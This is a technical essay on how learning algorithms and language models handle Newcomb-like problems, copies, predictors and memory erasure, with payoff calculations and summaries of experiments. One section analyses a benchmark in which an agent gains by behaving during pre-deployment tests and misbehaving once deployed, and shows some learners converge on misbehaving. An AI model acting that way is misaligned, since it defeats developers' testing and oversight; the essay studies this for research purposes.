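Both of the driver's junctions are part of the same trip, so the learner records what he does at each and counts the payoff as his. An agent's records may not include what its copy does on another machine or what a predictor guesses the agent will do, but both still depend on the agent's policy. Two features of the training set-up determine how a learning algorithm responds to that dependence: whether the copy's actions appear in the learner's episodes, and whose reward the learner credits to those actions.

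### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Now let the players, A and B, be copies of one program that cooperates with probability p, and let them draw their actions independently. Each copy's expected payoff is

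V(p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. A policy-gradient learner multiplies a reward by the score of an action, which is 1/p for cooperating and −1/(1 − p) for defecting. The last two columns of the table multiply A's reward by the probability of each outcome and by the score of one copy's action.

| A | B | Probability | A's reward | Through A's action | Through B's action |
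|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | p² | 3 | 3p | 3p |
| Cooperates | Defects | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | p(1 − p) | 5 | −5p | 5(1 − p) |
| Defects | Defects | (1 − p)² | 1 | −(1 − p) | −(1 − p) |
| Total | | | | −1 − p | 4 − p |

If the learner credits A's reward to A's action alone, its expected update is −1 − p. This is negative for every p, so it learns to defect and gets a reward of 1. Crediting the same reward to B's action too adds 4 − p to the update, for a total of 3 − 2p. This total is the slope of V(p) and is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the learner learns to cooperate and gets 3.

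Common ways of training two agents differ in this respect. *Independent learners* have separate parameters, and each maximises its own reward. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as the standard method for repeated games of this kind and calls such agents selfish learners. Two independent learners that start identical stay identical on average, but each moves by −1 − p and learns to defect.

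Developers can also train one network that plays both sides. If they credit each action with the reward of the copy that took it, the two updates add up to −2(1 + p), and the network still learns to defect. The copies have the same p because they share weights, but they draw their actions separately, so each update measures only the effect of changing one copy's action without changing the other's. If the developers credit each action with the sum of both rewards, each action contributes 3 − 2p and the network learns to cooperate.

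| Set-up | Expected update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, own rewards | −1 − p for each | Both defect |
| Shared weights, separate rewards | −2(1 + p) | Both defect |
| Shared weights, A's reward for both actions | 3 − 2p | Both cooperate |
| Shared weights, summed rewards | 2(3 − 2p) | Both cooperate |

The last two rows differ only by a factor of 2. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two are proportional in any symmetric game, provided both players follow the same policy. If the network also received a label showing whether it was A or B, it could learn a separate probability of cooperating for each. Crediting A's reward to both actions would then change A's probability by −1 minus B's probability, and B's by 4 minus A's, so A would learn to defect and B to cooperate. This outcome gives A its highest payoff, 5. With summed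 rewards, both would still cooperate.

Value-based learners reach the same outcomes. If a copy averages only its own rewards, its value estimates are 3p for cooperating and 1 + 4p for defecting, so defecting always has the higher estimate. If it averages the mean of both copies' rewards, the estimates become (5 + p)/2 and (2 + 3p)/2, so cooperating always has the higher estimate.

### A difference in goals or in decision rules?

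A cooperating network need not be an evidential reasoner. Consider a causal thirder who wants A's payoff to be high but doesn't know whether it is A or B. It has credence 1/2 in being each, so it values cooperating over defecting by

½(−1 − p) + ½(4 − p) = (3 − 2p)/2,

and it cooperates. A causal thirder with the same credences that wants a high payoff for itself, whichever copy it is, values cooperating at −1 − p relative to defecting. The two have the same credences and the same decision rule, but different goals. The driver's problem never raised this issue, because he wants the same final payoff at both junctions.

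Replacing the copy with an unrelated player who cooperates with a fixed probability q would distinguish the explanations. For a learner trained on summed rewards, cooperating yields an expected total reward 3 − 2q higher than defecting. This difference is positive for any q, so the learner would cooperate with anyone whose reward counted in the sum. An evidential reasoner who cared only about its own payoff would cooperate with its copy but defect against the unrelated player.

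Training can also produce evidential behaviour without shared rewards if the copies draw their actions from the same random numbers. Their actions then always match, so crediting a copy's own action with its own reward gives an update of 3 − 1 = 2 in favour of cooperating. This has the same effect as holding one exploratory action for a whole episode, because the records contain only cases where both copies acted alike.

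Another approach is to have the agent predict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own future actions as well as their environment. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it can cooperate with its copy for the sake of its own reward. Standard agents, which treat their policy as separate from the world, defect. The paper proves that self-predicting agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, if the possibilities it considers include the true one. Self-prediction makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since the agent must also believe that its choices are linked to its copy's.

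When the game is repeated, copies that remember the last round can punish defection, so cooperation may pay even for a causal reasoner. Learners don't always discover this. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), policy-gradient agents trained against each other failed to learn to cooperate even under very favourable payoffs. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes Q-learners that switch from always defecting to cooperating if their initial estimates are suitably optimistic. They learn a policy called Pavlov, which repeats an action after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one.

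### Newcomb's problem and the missing term

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box that holds a smaller, certain prize ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is in the box, while evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing.

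In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the plan is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always one-boxing is the best plan, with a payoff of 10. But a policy-gradient learner compares the two actions across rounds it has played, and in each round the predictor's guess is independent of the learner's sampled action. If the predictor guesses one-boxing with probability p, the expected update toward one-boxing is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, so the learner learns to two-box and gets 5.

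The true slope is +5, and the +10 that REINFORCE misses comes from the predictor's response to p. Raising p by a small amount ε raises the probability that the box is full by ε, which adds 10ε to the expected reward whatever the agent then takes. REINFORCE omits this effect because its derivation assumes that only the action probabilities depend on the policy's parameters. Here the probability that the box is full equals p, so it depends on them too, and its derivative belongs in the gradient. The learner has no record of that derivative.

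This Newcomb problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5 instead of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prediction acts like a copy's move drawn from the same policy. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

If the learner could see how the predictor responds to its parameters, it could add the missing term. Aghajohari and colleagues do this with an opponent they call the detective, a neural network that receives information about the agent's policy and learns to respond in its own interest. The agent's update includes the score of the detective's action with respect to the agent's parameters, which they can calculate because they have the detective's network. For a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they replaced the network with an opponent that searches the possible continuations of the game for its best response. Agents trained against both this opponent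 and themselves learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Agents trained only against this opponent learned a version that starts by defecting.

### Why value-based learners usually two-box

Two-boxing has an expected reward of 10p + 5, which is higher than one-boxing's 10p at every p. It is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, and a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on any other. A learner that stopped exploring while it was one-boxing could continue to one-box, because it would never discover that two-boxing would give it a reward of 15.

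Some learners never settle on a policy, and these can end up mostly one-boxing. Suppose a learner has played 1,000 rounds one-boxing with probability p = 0.9 and 1,000 with p = 0.1. It took each action mostly when the predictor was likely to predict that action. As a result, one-boxing averages 8.2 over all the rounds and two-boxing averages 6.8, although two-boxing was better by 5 under each policy. The pooled averages reflect a correlation between policy and prediction, which appears only in data from more than one policy.

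An ε-greedy learner can produce such data by itself. Let ε be 0.1 and the step size small and constant, and let the predictor always know the current policy. If the learner starts with both entries at zero and favours one-boxing, the entry for two-boxing slowly rises until it overtakes the other. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor stops filling the box, and the entry for two-boxing soon falls back. The learner ends up favouring one-boxing in about 83% of rounds and gets 8.8 on average. If it starts out favouring two-boxing, it stays there and gets 5.5. (A long run of bad luck can tip the switching learner into lasting two-boxing, but this becomes rarer as the step size shrinks.)

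This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' results. They prove that if exploration dies out and an action's long-run frequency falls to zero, even though the action looks better whenever the learner tries it, then the action must be worse as a regular policy. Two-boxing is worse in this sense, since it yields 5 as a regular policy and one-boxing yields 10.

### Changing the whole policy at once

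A learner can capture the missing term without knowing anything about the predictor if it compares policies instead of actions. *Evolution strategies* do this by making small random changes to all the parameters, running each changed policy, and moving towards the changes that earned more. At p = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, the learner could try p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. The predictor responds to each policy, so the average payoffs are 8 and 7. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives the correct slope, +5.

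The same method solves the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. If the learner changes the weights that A and B share, it can measure the slope 3 − 2p from A's reward alone, without a record of what B did, and it learns to cooperate. If it changes only A's weights, it measures a slope of −1 − p and learns to defect.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general framework for environments that react to the learner's policy. They study *repeated retraining*, in which developers deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one, and so on. Under certain conditions this converges to a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best in the environment it brings about. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only stable policy, because each round of retraining treats the predictor's expectation as fixed,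 and two-boxing is then best whatever the predictor expects.

The stable policy can be worse than the *performatively optimal* one, which has the highest payoff once the environment has reacted. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds the optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm estimates the gradient by shifting the policy a distance δ forward and backward along random directions and comparing how the two versions perform in the environments they bring about. The guarantee requires that the environment reacts smoothly and that the learner receives a bonus for randomness that is large compared with the strength of the reaction, so the result is optimal for the payoff plus the bonus. Without a large enough bonus, the algorithm still reaches a policy where the slope is nearly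 zero, which may not be the best one.

The main drawback is that the learner needs many rounds. The payoff of a single round of Newcomb's problem varies by several points, while the policies p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 differ by only 1 on average. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 1, the learner needs about 1,500 rounds with each policy. With δ = 0.01 it needs about 156,000, because the difference to be measured is ten times smaller. A large δ introduces no error here because the payoff is linear in p, but it would if the payoff were curved. Learning takes even longer when the environment contains another learner. Aghajohari and colleagues regard evolution strategies as unscalable in that case, because the opponent has to be retrained from scratch against every changed policy.

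The predictor also has to base its guess on the changed agent. If it uses last month's version, this month's small changes don't affect the box during the test, and the learner again measures −5.

Bell and colleagues mention a possible compromise, a network that learns to predict a policy's payoff from a description of the policy, but they consider it an open question whether this is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements another alternative for simple Newcomb-like problems, an agent that plans for the worst case among several hypotheses about its environment.

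### Predictors as simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner could reach the best plan by changing its beliefs about where it is. Suppose the predictor guesses by simulating the agent. An agent facing the boxes then can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box.

In the version with payoffs of 10 and 5, the predictor can fill the box with the right probability by running one simulation and copying its choice. A thirder has credence 1/2 in being the simulation, where one-boxing gains 10, and 1/2 in being the real agent, where it loses 5, so one-boxing is better by 2.5 on average. Multiplying this by 2, the expected number of moments of choice, gives 5, which is the slope of the plan's payoff.

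A learner whose records contain only its real choices learns as if it were certain that it was not in a simulation. If the developers built the predictor by querying the agent's own policy, they could fix this by adding each query to the episode and crediting it with the final payoff. The simulated choices would then contribute the missing +10, and ordinary REINFORCE would learn to one-box.

The method extends to unreliable predictors. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the opaque box may hold $1,000,000, the transparent box holds $1,000, and the predictor is right 75% of the time. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin, then simulating the agent after tails or filling the box at random after heads. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one moment of choice after heads and two after tails. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3, and a double halfer's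 is 1/4.

The causal thirder and the causal double halfer would both one-box, but only the thirder's choice always matches the better plan. Suppose the transparent box holds X dollars. One-boxing is the better plan if X is less than $500,000. The causal thirder one-boxes up to the same limit, because ⅓ · 1,000,000 = ⅔ · 500,000, but the causal double halfer starts two-boxing once X exceeds about $333,000.

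### Which predictors can be simulated?

A predictor may respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe the response by a *dependence function* F, which gives the predictor's action probabilities for each policy of the agent. A predictor can implement F by running N simulations of the agent and acting on the results exactly when F is a polynomial of degree at most N that can be written with no negative coefficients. Each coefficient corresponds to what the predictor does after a particular combination of simulated choices. For such predictors, every optimal plan is ratifiable for a causal thirder who thinks it might be in one of the simulations. The ratifiable policies are again those that no small change improves to first order, however the simulations are set up.

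As before, this includes some bad policies. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when two simulations both one-box. One-boxing with probability p is then worth 5 − 5p + 10p², which has a slope of 20p − 5. The causal thirder would ratify always one-boxing, which is worth 10, but also always two-boxing, which is worth 5, and p = 1/4, which is the worst policy. Even a learner that recorded both simulations would learn to two-box if it started with p below 1/4.

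Cooper and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who decides twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, the twin cooperates at each decision with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The twin would cooperate this often if it ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea therefore has credence 6/7 in being one of the six simulations. She would ratify the optimal plan, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88 and is worth 2.19. She would also ratify never cooperating, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst plan and is worth 1.68.

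A predictor cannot produce some smooth responses exactly by simulating the agent a finite number of times. Suppose it should act with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of choosing the first of two actions. This probability is 1 at p = 1/2 and 0 when the agent is deterministic. However many simulations the predictor runs, an agent with p = 1/2 may by chance make the same choice in all of them. The predictor must then refrain from acting, because a deterministic agent could have produced the same results, but at p = 1/2 it must always act.

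If F is merely continuous, a predictor that runs many simulations and responds to the observed frequencies can approximate it. As the number of simulations grows, the optimal plans of the approximate problems, which are all ratifiable, approach the optimal plans of the original problem. Being a limit of ratifiable policies is a weak condition, because approximations with many tiny wiggles can make almost any policy such a limit. The optimal plans differ from other policies in that every sequence of increasingly good approximations has ratifiable policies that approach them.

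If F is differentiable, no limit is necessary. The agent can use a model of the predictor that is accurate only for small changes to the policy it expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues also show how to avoid simulations, by weighting each place the agent might be by how strongly the behaviour there responds to the agent's policy. They call this *generalised generalised thirding*. The ratifiable policies are again those that no small change improves to first order, and they include every optimal plan.

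### Where the beliefs cannot be repaired

The approach fails when predictors are discontinuous. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best plan is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this plan also expects the wine to be good. Drinking then gains 1 if it is the real agent, and makes no difference if it is inside the demon's prediction, because the real agent will abstain anyway. So it prefers to drink as long as it has some credence in being real. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can avoid this problem if it gives some credence to being an existing exact copy of the agent and none to situations that cannot occur.

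A learning algorithm would do better with the wine than this causal reasoner does. While it explores, its probability of drinking is above zero, so the wine is always poisoned and every payoff it records for drinking is −100. It never gets the good wine that tempts the reasoner, so it learns to abstain and loses only when it occasionally drinks to explore.

Cooper and colleagues also need to assume that the agent and its simulation draw their actions independently. In their example, the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. With independent draws, the best plan is to pick a box at random, for an expected gain of $0.50. If the real and simulated agents always draw the same action, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best plan is to take neither.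 A causal reasoner that expects to take neither assigns each box an even chance of holding $3, so it prefers to buy one. A learner that averaged its own results would decline, because every box it had bought was empty.

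## Do trained agents behave as the analysis predicts?

A rest point describes how a learner behaves in the problem it trains on while its weights are still being updated. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network's behaviour in a new problem depends on how it generalises. An experiment can therefore confirm the analysis of an algorithm without showing which decision theory the trained agent follows in other problems.

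Gözel's training runs and Kohler and colleagues' decision-tree experiments have already given some evidence about training on aliased problems. The experiments with predictors and copies are fewer and simpler.

### Learners in Newcomb's problem

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested SARSA on a problem in which two underwater robots each choose whether to repair two leaking oil wells. If both robots make repairs, each loses 2,000. If only one does, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. In the Newcomb version, a predictor's guess matches the learner's action with probability q. Repairing, which corresponds to one-boxing, has an expected payoff of −2,000q − 4,000(1 − q), and not repairing has −3,000q − 1,000(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.75, and repairing is better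 when q is higher.

The SARSA learner had a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and explored 10% of the time. Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps, it learned to repair when the predictor was very accurate and not to repair when accuracy was low. Near q = 0.75 it chose more or less at random. A learner that averaged its payoffs came closer to the exact threshold. Bootstrapping did no harm here. The learner faces the same choice next whatever it does now, so both entries shift by the same amount.

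SARSA can learn to one-box in Meyer and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's guess is tied to the action the learner samples. The learner's data therefore contain the correlation that an evidential reasoner would use, but they don't show whether the action causes the guess or merely matches it. In Bell and colleagues' version, the guess is independent of the sampled action, and value-based learners usually two-box.

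In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, the opponent repairs with a fixed probability. Whatever the opponent does, repairing increases the learner's loss by 1,000 and reduces the opponent's by 2,000. Learners trained only on their own losses learned not to repair, while those trained on the sum of both players' losses learned to repair. The second result matches the earlier prediction that a learner trained on summed rewards cooperates even with a player that is not its copy.

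A more recent experiment appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its infra-Bayesian agent, the worst-case planner mentioned earlier, assigns its hypotheses no probabilities. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the other box holds 1, and the predictor has accuracy α. One-boxing with probability p is worth

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p,

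so one-boxing is the better plan if α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it calculated the answer and had nothing to learn. No classical learner took part in this test. The analysis implies that REINFORCE would have an expected update of −1 towards one-boxing at every accuracy. At α = 0.9, it would end up with 2 instead of 9.

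The paper compares its agent with classical agents on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown rewards. In risky worlds, the arm that usually gives the higher reward occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a greedy Bayesian agent assumed that 1% were, its median loss relative to the best policy was 609.6, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's assumption was correct, its median loss was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. These results show how caution can help or hurt, but they do not bear on one-boxing because the bandits involve no predictor.

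### Tests in simulation as a test bed

The simulation problems in the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues would allow a sharper comparison between algorithms. A developer tests an agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves in every test. In the standard example, the agent again gets 0 for failing a test and, once deployed, 10 for misbehaving or 1 for behaving. Larger versions have several rounds of deployment and several scenarios, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous car. Repeated testing screens out agents that often misbehave and gives a misaligned agent a reason to behave.

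Suppose the developer always runs n tests. An agent that behaves with probability x has an expected return of xⁿ(10 − 9x), which is highest at x = 10n/(9n + 9), or at x = 1 if n is 9 or more. Learners that use complete returns have a rest point at this maximum. One-step SARSA rests where its entry for misbehaving equals 1, as the driver's entry for exiting did, which happens when 10xⁿ = 1 + x + … + xⁿ.

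| Number of tests | Probability of behaving, best plan | Probability of behaving, one-step SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is larger in one of Tewolde and colleagues' own examples, where the developer runs each test with probability 4/5 and stops after two at most. The expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)(10 − 9x).

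The best plan is to behave with probability 0.55, which gives an expected payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving gives 2, because the developer deploys the agent untested a fifth of the time, and a causal thirder would ratify that policy too. One-step SARSA assigns misbehaving a higher value than behaving, whatever the agent's current probability of behaving, so it learns always to misbehave. These are predictions, since Tewolde and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

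### How memory removes aliasing, and when aliasing returns

An agent no longer confuses two moments if its input includes something that distinguishes them. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a *memory demand structure* as a set of time steps that predicts the next state and reward as well as the whole history does. In a fully observable problem, the current step is enough. In a T-maze, where a cue at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end, the agent must also remember the cue.

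In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) let the agent write to an external memory whose contents are part of its observation. In their recall task, every state looks the same, and the agent gets a reward only if it takes three different actions in the right order. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random, which succeeds in one of 27 episodes on average, but it can succeed every time if it can record its last action.

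The agent first has to learn to use the memory, though. Until the driver learns to leave himself a note at the first junction, the two junctions look alike and his estimates still mix them. In another of Toro Icarte and colleagues' problems, neither Q-learning nor an actor-critic method learned to use a one-bit memory reliably. The agents did much better with a memory that could store only observations they had actually made. Gözel's networks had a similar difficulty, since they gained little from seeing 32 past values.

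A recurrent network's internal state and a language model's context can distinguish moments in the same way. Aliasing returns if the system clears or shortens the context partway through an episode, or if it starts several instances from the same prompt, since each instance then receives the same input. A time stamp or an instance number would tell them apart if the network uses it.

### Erasing memory during training or afterwards

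If developers clear the context during training episodes, the learner trains on an aliased problem. The rest points derived earlier then apply, provided that rewards arriving after a reset still count towards actions taken before it. Suppose the training software instead treats each context as a separate episode. The driver then always records a reward of 0 for continuing at the first junction, because the payoff arrives in a later context. His estimates are 4p/(1 + p) for exiting and p/(1 + p) for continuing, so he learns to exit and earns nothing.

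If developers clear the memory only after training, the rest points do not apply, because the weights no longer respond to payoffs. Consider a driver who could remember the first junction during training and learned to continue there and exit at the second. If the erasure makes the second junction look exactly like the first, he will continue twice and get a payoff of 1, although the best plan without memory has an expected payoff of 4/3. If the erasure produces an input that never occurred in training, the payoffs alone do not determine what he will do, so two networks that performed equally well in training could respond differently.

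*The Memory Curse* (2026) tests language models in four repeated social dilemmas and varies how many past rounds they can see, from none to 80. Longer histories tended to reduce cooperation, but the size of the effect differed greatly between models and games. When Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every history length. Shortening the history also removes information about the other player, so this is not a clean test of self-locating uncertainty.

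### Language models and their copies

In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some questions test whether a model can work out what causal or evidential decision theory recommends, and others ask what the model itself would choose. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), that work was the first to establish that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. The 2026 paper adds that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

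Some answers do not show which decision rule a model follows. Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the dataset, cites a question in which an assistant notices that a learning program will make an AI agent behave more causally than evidentially. The question asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer, and Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a model with evidential views might also think a warning unnecessary. Excluding such questions, Cooper found 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Updateless and evidential reasoning lead to the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for updateless reasoning cannot explain most of the disagreements.

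Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a player whose decision-making was described as X% similar to theirs. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples per model at each step.

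When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) also defected at 0% similarity, but cooperated more as similarity rose and reached full cooperation at between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

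The six models behave as an evidential reasoner with selfish goals would. If they had been maximizing the sum of the players' rewards, they would have had a reason to cooperate with a dissimilar player too. Kundu and colleagues model such a selfish reasoner as treating the similarity b as the probability that the other player joins it in switching strategy. Switching from defection to cooperation then changes its expected payoff from 1 to 2b, so it gains by switching if b is above 1/2. An extra 3 points for each player whose partner cooperates lowers this threshold to 1/5, and an extra 7 lowers it to 1/9. With these bonuses, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the similarity reached 10% to 30%.

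The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, since it regularly cited the model's own payoff and rarely the total for both players. But written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced a choice. The models also often accepted the similarity score uncritically. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised those scores as noise, but they too sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A high score may therefore partly prompt cooperation directly, without any inference about the other player's choice. Kundu and colleagues also chose their models partly for cost, so the strongest systems may behave differently.

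*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) tests whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because the copies' choices are correlated with their own or simply because they are copies. Across seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. Their cooperation depended on the expected correlation, as evidential decision theory implies, rather than on a preference for copies.

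Telling models only that the other players are copies has less consistent effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a 20-round game in which each player receives 10 points per round and may contribute some to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally. In the games with real copies, four instances of one model played together, so each point an instance contributed returned 0.4 points to it, or 1.6 if all four contributed the same amount.

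Each model played 50 games under each set of instructions, either knowing that the other players were copies of it or believing they were just other AI agents. The instructions to maximise one's own payoff give the clearest comparison, because they hold the goal fixed. Under these instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing with copies, while Llama 4 Maverick contributed less. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no significant change. These results are harder to interpret because the game is repeated, so even a causal reasoner may contribute to encourage others to contribute later.

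### Does a network inherit the decision theory of its training rule?

Suppose developers train a network by policy gradients against copies of itself, crediting each copy only with its own reward. The updates reinforce defection, the action that causal decision theory recommends. The network could learn to defect as a habit specific to one game, or it could learn a general causal decision rule that produces the reinforced behaviour in all the training games and would carry over to new problems.

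*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* provides the best evidence that some effect of training does carry over. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether training a language model in a Newcomb-like environment would incline it towards causal decision theory in general. After reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas between twins, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, in a test with 1,000 samples. Without this training, the same model had cooperated with similar players in Kundu and colleagues' game. The result concerns one model and the theory it endorses, which may differ from the theory it acts on in an unfamiliar problem.

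Most training does not teach a network a particular pairing of self-locating credence and decision rule. If the network's context distinguishes all the moments of an episode and no copy or predictor responds to its policy, the four pairings recommend the same actions, so rewards cannot favour one over another, whatever the algorithm. Even the absent-minded driver's problem does not single out one pairing, because a causal thirder and an evidential double halfer both endorse the best plan.

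A language model can also acquire a decision theory before any reinforcement learning, because it learns to predict text that includes arguments about Newcomb's problem and descriptions of how people and programs choose. Like the self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, a model that can predict both its own choice and a similar model's choice has the predictions it needs for evidential reasoning, even if later training never rewards that reasoning.

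This would explain why many language models lean towards evidential answers even though policy-gradient training is common. It also fits the Kimi result, where the training problems did distinguish between the theories. Whether a network learns a causal rule should therefore depend less on which algorithm is used than on how often its training includes copies or predictors and whose rewards it receives.

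Inheriting a credence is even less likely. The averaging driver's weight of 3/5 on the first junction comes from how often he visited each junction in training, and nothing in his table would produce 1/3 for heads if he faced the Sleeping Beauty problem. A network would have to learn a general rule of weighting situations by how often they are visited, and then work out those frequencies in a problem it had never experienced. The language-model studies described here test only the decision rule, and there seems to be little or no published work on language models' credences in Sleeping Beauty.
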